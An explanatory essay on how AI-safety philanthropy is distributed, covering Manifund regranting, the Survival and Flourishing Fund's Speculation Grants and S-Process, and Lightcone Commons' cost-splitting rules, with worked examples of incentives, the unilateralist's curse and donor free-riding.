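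Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) then listed 34 people, and Manifund proposed $50,000 for each if it raised $2 million. That would spread the minimum sum over two or three times as many people as the original plan. The list includes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, two members of the Future Fund team that resigned in 2022. Many of the 34 had said yes, but Manifund didn't yet know whether others were interested.

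Manifund does not appear to have published how much the 2026 programme raised or who received a budget. It moved about $7.05 million to some 167 projects between January and 1 November 2026, but that total covers the whole platform and presumably includes $2.77 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads the Falcon Fund, which opened on Manifund in April 2026 with $500,000. The fund mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000, decides in about a week, and had given $140,000 in five grants by late September. So regranting continued in some form, but it's unclear whether the yearly programme reached even its minimum.

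### Laboratory employees who pay for part of their budget

Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI labs. They knew which projects were good but had little money to give, though Manifund says they now have more. It therefore wants them to fund part of their own regranting budgets in 2026, while it arranges fiscal sponsorship and payment. It piloted the idea with a microgrants programme that Leo Gao ran.

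Donors with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can also join as self-funded regrantors and make all the decisions themselves. Many donors keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend recipients later. According to Manifund, most of these accounts pay only established charities, so an independent researcher would need a fiscal sponsor to receive money from one. Manifund acts as the sponsor, gets the agreement signed and sends the money. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded after his first grant round that "sending money is terrible", and had Manifund handle the payments for later rounds.

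Self-funded regrantors can also make loans and investments, and repayments normally go back into their Manifund account for another project. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, arranged a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch. A donor can also promise to buy a particular piece of work, as with a $10,000 agreement for three long essays.

Someone spending their own money has a good reason to choose carefully. But Manifund can decline to renew an outside budget after poor grants, and it has no similar control over a person's own savings. A laboratory employee may also own shares in the company and, perhaps without noticing, be reluctant to fund research that would embarrass it. Publishing the reasons for each grant helps a little, but doesn't explain why other projects went unfunded.

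### Why one person might choose better

The main argument for regranting is that people know things about their colleagues that are hard to convey in a grant application. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made an early grant to Timaeus, one of whose founders he had mentored, and Richardson considers this an ideal use of a regrantor's private information. A donor could have known that Hubinger was an expert, but not which of his former mentees most deserved support.

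Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This can be true even if they are no better at judging projects, because someone with $100 million to give funds the best projects first, and their last few grants are only just above the funding bar. A new regrantor starts with the best project they know. The argument fails if the professional has already funded that project, and it gets weaker as the regrantor spends their budget.

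Regrantors can make more unusual choices because they decide alone. A fund that averages its managers' scores and requires 2.5 would reject a project with scores of 5, 1 and 1, because the average is 2.33. A regrantor who gave it a 5 could fund it, and would be publicly responsible if it went badly. Some of these projects will be mistakes, but a donor who accepts hits-based giving may prefer them to projects that everyone mildly likes.

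Regranting is also easy to expand. A foundation that wants to double its grants has to recruit and train staff and find managers for them, whereas Manifund can offer ten more researchers $50,000 each and increase the budgets of those who choose well. Regranting is therefore attractive if a lot of new money is about to arrive, but someone still has to judge which regrantors chose well, and the results of early research can take years to appear.

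### Part-time judges and grants to friends

One objection to regranting is that full-time specialists should make better grants than people who fit the work around another job. If each of the 13 regrantors in the 2025 programme had spent five hours a month on it for fifteen months, they would have had 975 hours in total, or just under seven for each grant. That is plenty for a $14,000 grant. But some regrantors at both the Future Fund and Manifund made no grants, which suggests that not everyone put in the time. Busy people are attractive as regrantors because they come across good projects through their work, but they are also the most likely to leave a budget unspent.

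A harder problem is that regrantors' private knowledge is mostly about friends, colleagues and former students. Hubinger's grant to a former mentee could look like favouritism to an outsider, but the relationship also made him well placed to judge. Manifund even allows regrantors to fund their own projects, though it examines those grants more closely. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she disclosed in her public note that her employer had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Disclosure like this lets readers discount her opinion, but it doesn't help someone with an equally good project who has never met a regrantor.

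Professional funders have conflicts of interest too, and regrantors' small budgets at least limit how much one person can give to a friend. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, whose website listed the Future Fund's chief executive as an adviser. The fund's staff chose that grant themselves, and it was more than seven times the total that Manifund's regrantors gave away in the 2025 programme.

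Publishing everything also has drawbacks. A regrantor may not want to write candidly about a person's weaknesses on a public page, and some security work shouldn't appear there at all. Manifund recommends other funders for grants unsuited to publication, but one of those, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed. The Future Fund chose not to publish its list of regrantors at launch. That probably spared them a lot of flattery and unwanted requests, but people outside their circles didn't know whom to ask. For small grants, Manifund's openness seems better, because other funders can read the regrantor's reasons and decide whether to add money.

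### The unilateralist's curse

Some projects could do harm, and giving many people the power to fund them makes it more likely that somebody will. Suppose a project would publish instructions for getting dangerous biological information out of AI models. Each regrantor who reads the proposal has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it deserves money. With one regrantor, the chance that the project gets funded is 5 percent. With 13 who judge independently, it is

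1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49 percent,

because only one of them has to make the mistake. With all 34 people on Manifund's 2026 list, it would be about 83 percent.

When any one of 34 regrantors can fund a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides, and that person has quite possibly missed something, even if every regrantor's judgment is as good as before. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

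The same arithmetic makes regranting good at funding unusual projects that most experts would pass over. In the table, each person has a 30 percent chance of recognising such a project. The last row adds a platform check that stops 80 percent of harmful grants but also 10 percent of good ones. All the percentages are assumptions.

| Who can approve the grant | Harmful project gets money | Good but unusual project gets money |
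|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 30% |
| A majority of three | 0.7% | 22% |
| Any one of 13 | 49% | 99% |
| Any one of 13, then a platform check | 10% | 89% |

A committee of three is very safe here, but it misses most of the good projects. Regranting with a competent check funds nearly all of the good projects, but also one in ten of the harmful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much damage they do. The worst likely outcome of a $600 travel grant is a wasted trip. In 2024, the regrantor Dan Hendrycks granted $190,000 for a set of 3,600 test questions about hazardous knowledge. More is at stake in a grant like that, so a second opinion is worth a few days' delay.

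The Future Fund's staff found few recommendations that looked harmful, and admitted that their caution might also have made them miss some worthwhile grants. Manifund has the equivalent of about two full-time staff, and its policy is to defer strongly to regrantors, so its staff may well catch fewer than 80 percent of harmful grants.

In practice regrantors don't judge independently, because they can read each other's comments and talk privately. A public warning from one of them could stop the rest. But a regrantor who turns a project down has little reason to say so in public, and the applicant can ask someone else. If twelve regrantors have said nothing about a proposal, the thirteenth can't tell whether they all rejected it or never read it. A regrantor considering a project that could do serious harm would be sensible to ask a few of the others before funding it.

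## Early grants that are judged and repaid later

After a single Speculator approves a Speculation Grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the fund formally reviews it in its slower yearly round. A regrantor's choices may never get a formal second review.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, pays for these grants. The programme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteer Speculators and $4 million. By February 2025, SFF had about 40 Speculators with combined budgets of roughly $20 million.

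### From request to payment

Suppose the researcher asks SFF for the $40,000 she needs for her open library. She first needs a fiscal sponsor, because SFF can't recommend grants to individuals without one. She then fills in a full application, which counts as both a Speculation Grant request and an entry for the next round. If she gets a grant, she must by default release the library under an open licence.

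The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects Speculators to tell each other what they decide. SFF says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. Charities typically receive the money about 20 business days after approval, but further checks can add one to three months. The researcher will therefore probably wait about two months from request to payment, even if all goes well.

The main round takes six to eight months. Its 2026 deadline was 22 April, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce recommendations in September and pay before the end of the year. If the researcher had applied in January, an early grant might have reached her in March. An early grant would have mattered much more if she had applied in May, because she would have missed the main round and had to wait for the next one.

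An early grant counts towards the amount the round recommends. If a grantee has already received *Y* dollars and the round recommends *Z*, she gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). If she received $15,000 early and the round recommends $40,000, she gets another $25,000. If the round recommends only $10,000, she keeps the $15,000 and gets nothing more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how this worked for applicants. The last column lists matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises donations elsewhere.

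| Organisation | Early grant | Round's recommendation | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $20,000 | $783,000 | $763,000, including a $200,000 matching pledge |
| Timaeus | $70,000 | $276,000 | $206,000, all as a matching pledge |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | Nothing |

Of the 88 recommendations in the list, 82 went to projects that already had an early grant. Those grants total $7.67 million, and half were for $40,000 or less. Only seven exceeded the round's recommendation for the same project, by a combined $590,000.

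That makes the Speculators look very good, but the list includes only projects that were chosen for funding in the round. The seven cases account for the whole $590,000, so the figure leaves out any early grants to applicants who were then recommended for nothing. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $2.51 million in payments beyond what its evaluators had recommended, though that total includes a grant Tallinn made to MIT on his own.

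### How a Speculator's budget changes

SFF records each early grant as an "impact future", an entry in its accounts that changes the Speculator's budget after the next round. Speculators never receive any of this money themselves. SFF subtracts the grant from the Speculator's budget straight away, and after the round it adds an amount that depends on how highly the evaluators valued the project. In simpler notation than SFF uses, the rule is:

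new budget = *B* − *Y* + *v* × (*S* ÷ *V*)

- *B* is the Speculator's budget before the grant.
- *Y* is the size of the grant.
- *v* is the value that Tallinn's evaluators give to the first *Y* dollars for the project. The most valuable dollar in the round counts as $1, so *v* can't be more than *Y*.
- *V* is the sum of *v* over all the early grants that SFF is settling.
- *S* is the total that Tallinn chooses to put back into Speculators' budgets.

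In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The evaluators value it at $33,000, and Tallinn sets *S* at three times *V*. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 back, so her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

The table adds two invented Speculators, Ben and Chloe, who each made a $50,000 grant in the same round. *V* is then $45,000 and *S* is $135,000.

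| | Evaluators' value (*v*) | Added to budget | Net change after the $50,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $33,000 | $99,000 | +$49,000 |
| Ben | $12,000 | $36,000 | −$14,000 |
| Chloe | $0 | $0 | −$50,000 |

The three Speculators gave away $150,000 and got back $135,000, so the programme as a whole shrank by $15,000. If Tallinn had chosen a larger *S*, the programme would have grown, and Ben might have gained too. Tallinn decides how much to put back, so the programme's growth from $4 million to $20 million is weak evidence that Speculators choose well. The rule is better at showing which Speculators the evaluators agreed with most.

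If Alice is also an evaluator in the round, SFF removes her valuations before it settles her grant. SFF can change the whole procedure if problems appear, since none of its rules are binding.

### Quick money and an entry ticket

Speculation Grants also largely determine which applications enter the main round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), only applications with a Speculation Grant were guaranteed eligibility that year. The same rule applied in 2026, when a Speculator had until 6 May, two weeks after the main round's deadline, to approve a grant that would count. Evaluators had to at least skim every application with a Speculation Grant. They could also add applications without one, but rarely did.

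The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This percentage counts only applications that reached the evaluators, so Speculators may still have turned down most requests. Suppose 1,000 people apply, Speculators approve 100, and evaluators add four others. Then 100 of the 104 evaluated applications, or 96 percent, have an early grant, although Speculators approved 10 percent of the requests.

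SFF does not appear to publish the real approval rate, so the filter could be loose or very strict. But given the 95 percent figure, the evaluators will probably never assess a project that none of the 40 or so Speculators likes.

Some early grants look more like a way to get a project into the round than emergency money. In the 2025 list, 20 of the 82 grants were for $20,000 or less. The Future Society, an AI policy group, received $10,000 early and a recommendation of $336,000 from the round. The $10,000 was probably useful, but getting into the round was worth far more. Small grants let a Speculator get many projects considered without using much of the budget, which is good for applicants. But a $10,000 grant made only for that purpose doesn't meet the urgent need for money that the programme was also meant to serve.

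### Lightcone Commons' direct grants

Oliver Habryka helped design the Speculation Grants process. His organisation later ran a separate funding round called Lightspeed Grants, which in 2023 let applicants request a "venture grant" if they needed an answer within 14 days. SFF's Speculators handled these requests and could use their existing budgets to fund them. These venture grants were the forerunner of the direct grants on *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's new platform.

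A funder on the platform can give a budget to anyone it trusts, and that person can make grants immediately. Suppose one of these grantors pays the researcher $10,000, and her library is then awarded $40,000 in the next round. The first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget, and the researcher receives the other $30,000. If the library is awarded nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller.

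Several funders can contribute to the refill, because everyone who wants to support the library shares the cost of the award. A funder that pays early may therefore get part of its money back from others, which gives funders one less reason to wait for each other.

Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons has no automatic reward for a very good choice. A grantor with $100,000 who makes ten grants of $10,000 gets $70,000 back if the round fully covers seven of them. Another round with the same success rate leaves $49,000. *Lightcone Commons* encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices are later rated highly, and to refund part of a grant that almost succeeded in the round. Without these payments, a cautious grantor would fund only projects that the round was almost certain to support.

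Projects on Lightcone Commons don't need an early grant to enter a round, so grantors have no reason to make small grants just to qualify them. Funders can also choose how much checking a direct grant gets. They can review it themselves, have the platform's staff go through a checklist, or have the money sent as soon as possible. Habryka planned only a limited number of direct grants for the first round. For later rounds, he aims for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one to two weeks of applying.

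### When harm counts as zero

Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so nobody should fund it. But if evaluators can't score a project below zero, its expected score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. A backer would then do better with this project than with a safe one certain to do 9 units of good.

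In an impact market, investors buy certificates in a charitable project and profit if it turns out well. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that the certificates are worth nothing whether the project is disastrous or merely has no effect, so an investor can treat a disaster as no worse than a failure.

SFF's impact futures resemble these certificates, although nobody can trade them or make money from them. SFF's rules set an upper limit on *v*, with no mention of values below zero. If zero is the lowest value, a Speculator who spends $50,000 on a project loses $50,000 of budget whether the project is a disaster or a harmless failure.

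The upper limit makes long shots less attractive, because even a spectacular success counts for at most $1 per dollar. But SFF measures every grant against the best dollar in the round, so a success far greater than the rest would reduce the other scores to almost nothing and take most of *S*. The table shows how much this matters, assuming 80 early grants of $50,000 each, a total of $4 million that Tallinn puts back in full, and one grant that has a 10 percent chance of getting the top score and otherwise scores zero.

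| | Each other grant is worth half as much as a success | Each other grant is worth a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the budget if the gamble succeeds | $99,000 | $2.23 million |
| Average over many such gambles | $9,900 | $223,000 |
| Average net change after the $50,000 grant | −$40,100 | +$173,000 |

In the first case, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget should avoid the gamble, even though nobody subtracts anything for harm. In the second, taking the gamble would greatly increase the Speculator's expected budget. SFF's rounds are probably closer to the first case, because evaluators who thought one project was a hundred times better than the rest would be unlikely to spread money over 88 recommendations.

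SFF's evaluators also tend to judge a project within months, before anyone knows how it turned out, so they mostly have to assess its prospects, as the Speculator did. If they see that the gamble has an expected value of −8, they should give it nothing, and its backer gains nothing by taking the risk. This is a strong reply to the objection, but it depends on the evaluators noticing the danger.

Some evaluators may notice a problem with a grant and still not stop it. SFF's method for setting amounts favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if others are not. In 2025, at least two evaluators publicly disendorsed the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a company that had already been awarded $305,000 in early money. SFF still recommended $667,000 in that round. The published rule for settling early grants does not explicitly deduct anything for such objections. About 40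 people can each approve a grant alone, which also exposes the programme to the unilateralist's curse.

Another reply is that prizes also reward success without penalizing harm, and long-running prize contests don't seem to cause regular disasters. Speculators have even less reason to gamble than prize contestants, since they can only win more money to give away. Someone who wants to do good with that money would hardly fund a harmful project to get it. But the rule could do damage even if nobody tried to exploit it. Speculators who take reckless risks in good faith and get lucky receive larger budgets, so they can take bigger risks next time.

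One possible safeguard is for funders to refuse to pay more for a success than the project seemed to be worth beforehand. For markets in certificates, James Payor suggested compulsory insurance that pays out if a project turns out to be harmful. Insurers would put up collateral and have to own enough certificates in good projects to offset the harm they had insured. This would require accurate estimates of harm, and evaluators who had those could enter a negative value instead. For SFF, the easiest fix would probably be to allow negative values of *v* and subtract them from the Speculator's budget.

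### Predicting the evaluators

Speculators can increase their budgets by predicting what the next evaluators will like, even if they aren't good at finding useful projects. SFF openly tells them that this is the best way to grow their budgets. The rule also doesn't account for counterfactual impact. A Speculator can earn as much credit for giving the first $10,000 to a famous organisation, which another Speculator would have let into the round the next day, as for discovering an unknown researcher, and the famous organisation is the safer choice.

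SFF brings in new evaluators every year, which makes it harder for Speculators to cater to one person's taste. But some evaluators are also Speculators. Nine of the twelve evaluators in 2025 agreed to be named, and five of those nine were also on SFF's public list of Speculators. Four of the first seven evaluators that *Lightcone Commons* announced are on that list too. Removing Alice's own valuations doesn't help much if the other evaluators read the same blogs and know the same people. The overlap may exist because both jobs need good judgement, which is scarce, but it still makes agreement between Speculators and evaluators weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

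At least one early Speculator didn't try to please the evaluators. Aaronson (2022) invited his blog's readers to suggest small, little-known charities for his $200,000 in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* He didn't plan to focus on AI risk because others at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already covered it well, and he listed advanced maths and science education as his first interest. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 early grants, including eight, worth $190,000, for maths and science education. If most of those were his, he spent nearly his whole budget on projects that other Speculators would probably have missed and that evaluators focused on AI might not have valued.

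To find out whether Speculators choose well, someone would have to check on their projects a few years later and compare the results with the evaluators' scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, but it could start with the seven projects from 2025 whose early grants were larger than the round's recommendations. If several of those turn out to be among the best on the list, the Speculators saw something the evaluators missed, and the rule reduced their budgets for making good choices.

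## Splitting the cost of grants among several funders

If two donors each think a researcher's $40,000 library is worth $60,000 of their own money, each would fund it alone if necessary, but would rather the other paid. Lightcone Commons points out that for-profit investors want to be first because early investors get the most equity per dollar. Donors get no equity, so they prefer to wait for others to give.

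If the two never speak, a donor who pays comes out $20,000 ahead by their own reckoning, whatever the other does. A donor who waits gains $60,000 if the other pays and nothing otherwise. Waiting and paying are equally attractive when the other donor has a one in three chance of paying, since a third of $60,000 is $20,000. If each donor does pay with that probability, neither can do better by changing their mind, and these are the results:

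| What the donors do | Chance | The library receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 44% | Nothing |
| Only one pays | 44% | $40,000 |
| Both pay | 11% | $80,000 |

So the library gets nothing almost half the time, even though either donor would have paid for it alone, and one time in nine it gets double what it needs. The donors gain $20,000 each on average. If they had agreed to pay half each, they would have gained $40,000 each every time.

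Two donors can settle one library with a phone call. Ten donors looking at 200 applications need some kind of rule.

### How the S-Process hands out money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used one such rule, the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), since 2019. Each evaluator estimates how much good a further dollar would do at each project, and how that value falls as the project gets more money. SFF calls this a marginal utility function. The funder fills in similar functions for the evaluators to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

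An algorithm then distributes the money in small amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the evaluators take turns, and on each turn the next amount goes to the project where that evaluator thinks it would now do the most good.

For example, a funder has $80,000 and assigns $40,000 to each of two evaluators, Dana and Emil, based on his trust in them. The evaluators are considering the library, a benchmark and a training course. The table shows how much each evaluator values each additional $10,000 for a project, on a scale where 10 is best.

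| Project | Evaluator | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Dana | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Library | Emil | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmark | Dana | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Benchmark | Emil | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Course | Dana | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Course | Emil | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Dana goes first, and each turn is worth $10,000.

| Turn | Evaluator | Choice | Value to that evaluator |
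|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | Library, first $10,000 | 10 |
| 2 | Emil | Course, first | 9 |
| 3 | Dana | Library, second | 8 |
| 4 | Emil | Benchmark, first | 8 |
| 5 | Dana | Benchmark, second | 6 |
| 6 | Emil | Course, second | 6 |
| 7 | Dana | Library, third | 5 |
| 8 | Emil | Benchmark, third | 3 |

The library and the benchmark get $30,000 each, and the course gets $20,000. Dana values the first $10,000 for the benchmark at 7, but Emil has already provided it by turn 5, so she considers the second $10,000, which she values at 6. This keeps the algorithm from paying twice for the same thing. The researcher is $10,000 short of what she asked for. If the funder trusted Dana with another $10,000, it would go to the library.

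The library does well because Dana loves it, while a project that everybody mildly likes can do badly. In 2025 SFF therefore added an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of all the real evaluators' functions. Of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation, $676,000 came from the average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, got nothing from the average and $1.56 million from three evaluators in what SFF calls its Freedom Track.

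Groups with the same number of evaluators can direct very different amounts of money. SFF's Freedom Track had three evaluators, who looked for ways to use AI to strengthen human freedom. SFF expected them to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million, almost as much as the six evaluators in the Main Track. The three in the Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million. Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, so the algorithm's output was more like a detailed proposal than a binding decision.

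### Recommended, pledged and paid

The totals below combine each year's rounds and come mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The totals for 2023 to 2025 include some money that SFF still expected to send when it announced them.

| Year | SFF's estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $1M–$2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M–$4.5M | $5.4M |
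| 2021 | $17M–$22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $13M–$18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M–$31M | $42.3M, including $9.6M through Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $6M–$19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.9M |

Every year met or exceeded its estimate, and several far exceeded it, so an applicant who skips a round because it seems too small may be making a mistake.

For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants. Some early grants exceeded their recommendations, which brought the total to $34.92 million. When the fund announced this, grantees had received only $6.74 million, all of it through Speculation Grants. About $18.5 million was awaiting payment, and the remaining $9.7 million was pledged to match outside donations.

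A funder can also split a cost with donors who aren't involved in its decision by making a matching pledge, which pays out as the grantee raises money from them. SFF introduced its matching programme in 2025, partly to make organisations less dependent on its own rounds. PIBBSS, which supports researchers from other sciences who want to work on AI safety, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, of which $994,000 was a matching pledge. Matching rates vary, and to collect the full pledge PIBBSS would have to raise $994,000 elsewhere at a rate of 1x, or about $331,000 at 3x.

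The algorithm also boosted applicants who accepted a pledge, by counting the good that the outside donations would do. That makes sense if the pledge persuades people to give, but an organisation with loyal supporters may get the boost for donations it would have received anyway. A commenter on the launch of *Lightcone Commons*, who had applied to SFF with a matching pledge, thought that lots of matching has this problem. Habryka dropped the special treatment of matching pledges from his platform, where evaluators can weigh a matching offer like any other evidence.

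SFF planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to Shapira (2026), one of that year's evaluators, in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* SFF does not appear to have published the final total.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another of the 2026 evaluators, has now taken part in four SFF rounds. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) reports that the round had more money and much better projects than before, but that the process was under a lot of strain. More than 200 applications remained after SFF filtered out those without an initial endorsement. SFF expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, which works out at nine minutes per application. Zvi says he has consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time.

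### Lightcone Commons' rule

Tallinn was the only funder in the 2025 round, and the S-Process divided his money among the evaluators' choices. Lightcone Commons is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

Funders and evaluators on the platform each write a funding order, which lists what they would fund first, up to what amount, and what they would fund next. Funders can include evaluators in their order as well as projects. A funding order holds most of the information in Dana's table, because the turn-taking depended only on which number was higher, not by how much.

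The platform's other principle is that people who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. For Dana and Emil, who have equal budgets, every project gets the same amount as before, but the share each of them pays changes.

| | Dana, taking turns | Emil, taking turns | Dana, splitting costs | Emil, splitting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | $30,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
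| Benchmark | $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Course | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Emil slightly prefers the first $10,000 for the library to the third $10,000 for the benchmark. When they took turns, Dana had paid for the library before he got to it. Under the splitting rule he pays half of that first $10,000, and she pays more towards the benchmark.

Funders usually have unequal budgets. If funder A has $300,000 and wants a project to get up to $100,000, and funder B has $100,000 and wants it to get up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets. A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the last $50,000 alone, because A doesn't think the project needs it.

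| | A pays | B pays | The project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take part | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| B withdraws | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| A withdraws | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If B withdraws, the project loses $50,000, and A has $25,000 less for the rest of its list. The same recalculation happens for every other project A and B had in common, so one departure can alter many grants. B can leave without penalty until the end of the round, when every funder must approve its final allocation. If one funder changes its budget or the order of its list, all the others can respond. The funders then lock in their amounts and have two months to send the money. Lightcone Commons bans a funder that doesn't pay from all future rounds and tries to find a replacement. The ban matters much less to donors who have lost interest or no longer have the money than to those who want to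 return.

The platform also lets funders see the same applications. It imported recent ones from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. People who use Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, a form sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, also enter the main round. If the researcher had applied to three of these funders separately, each might have wondered whether the others would pay, but on the platform they can check.

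Sharing costs doesn't protect against the unilateralist's curse, because a funder who is alone in liking a dangerous project can pay for all of it, and the other funders can't veto the grant.

### The first round

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 23 October. He expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million. The tentative pledges in *Lightcone Commons* add up to about $24.3 million:

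- $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders gave at least $10 million
- about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Coefficient Giving has mostly given away
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund
- about $300,000 from two smaller donors

Tallinn's condition sensibly addresses the waiting problem by rewarding the others for going first, but it also made the round depend on Moskovitz. Without him, the other funders' pledges came to about $9.3 million, too little to meet the condition. If he had left and nobody had replaced him, Tallinn could have left too, shrinking the round by more than 60 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced its closure the month after Habryka published the list, which was another reason not to treat the pledges as settled.

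By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and had published a report on them. The grants may not all have been paid by then, because funders who locked in their amounts around 23 October would have until about 23 December to send the money, although Habryka told applicants that they should receive it within a month. Outsiders may never be able to count all of the money, since Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says each funder can choose whether to publish its grants.

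### What a round costs to run

The platform charges 3 percent on top of each grant, and evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them. For $20 million in grants, that is $600,000 for the platform and $400,000 for the evaluators. Funders who give large amounts pay lower rates. The 3 percent covers legal checks, contracts and payments, but a funder who handles these itself still pays it.

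Lightspeed Grants, Habryka's 2023 round, is the best available comparison. It received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the most they could use. One organiser thought $15 million to $20 million of this was worth funding by the usual standards, and that a longer search might have found another $5 million to $10 million. The round gave away $9.62 million.

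Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of staff time. If a month of staff time costs $10,000, the round cost $180,000, which is $300 per request and 1.9 percent of the money given away. Lightcone Commons' standard 5 percent fee on the same grants would have been $481,000. Some of the difference probably pays for software and for services that Lightspeed's staff time didn't cover. Still, a donor giving $500,000 would pay $25,000, far less than a year's salary if they hired a grantmaker instead.

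Habryka estimates that a donor also spends two to three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they need to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they want to choose projects directly.

### Whether donors can gain by misstating what they want

In the example with A and B, A can save money by leaving the project off its list. B likes the project enough to put its whole $100,000 into it. The project then gets the $100,000 that A wanted it to have, and A keeps $75,000 for other things.

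A can also understate its budget. If it declares only $100,000 and gives the other $200,000 away outside the platform, the two budgets look equal. A and B each pay half of the first $100,000, and B still covers the last $50,000. The project gets its full $150,000, but A saves $25,000 at B's expense. This only makes sense for A if nobody would have helped pay for the projects it funds outside the platform.

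A funder doesn't always gain by lying. If Dana pretended to have no interest in the benchmark, Emil would run out of money after its second $10,000. Dana would spend the savings on the last part of the library, which she values at 2, but the benchmark would not get its third $10,000, which she values at 4. Funder A gains by leaving out a project because somebody else will fund it as far as A wants anyway, whereas Emil can't fund the benchmark as far as Dana wants.

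Zvi thinks people can game the system to some extent, but not without being obvious, which defeats the purpose. He credits SFF with shutting out people who try. Habryka asks evaluators to write their order as if they were the only funder in the round, and by default everyone on the platform's funding side can see that order. If funders keep changing their allocations in response to each other, he will look for a compromise or, as a last resort, remove someone.

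This probably works against a funder who drops a project at the last minute, just after seeing that another funder will pay. It is weaker against one who reads everyone's orders first and never lists the project, because that looks the same as not liking it. The platform lets a new funder see nearly all the evaluations and simulate where its money would go before it commits anything. Donors need this to choose well, but it also shows them which projects they can leave to others. Funders also have many innocent reasons to give part of their budgets elsewhere.

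Reputation will probably discourage free-riding more than the rules do. The first round had eight listed funders, several of whom have worked together for years and expect to meet again every three months. If the platform attracts dozens of newly rich donors who don't know each other, as Habryka and Zvi hope, free-riding will be easier to hide.

### Paying evaluators by volume

The 2 percent fee gives evaluators a reason to want more money to direct, but no direct reason to prefer one applicant to another, because it is the same whichever project gets the money. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000 and one who directs $200,000 earns $4,000, though both have to do at least 60 to 80 hours of work in their first round. The easiest way to attract funders may be to recommend projects they already like. An evaluator who thinks the remaining projects are poor also loses income by telling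 a funder to save the money for next year.

The fee also slightly discourages small grants. Someone with $1 million to direct earns $20,000 whether she gives it to one large organisation or to 25 people like the researcher, and the second option takes far more reading. Habryka says that many of the most effective grants are small, so he presumably wants evaluators to do that reading, but the fee doesn't pay them extra for it. Lightspeed's flat $20,000 avoided both problems, but it paid the same for careless work as for excellent work.

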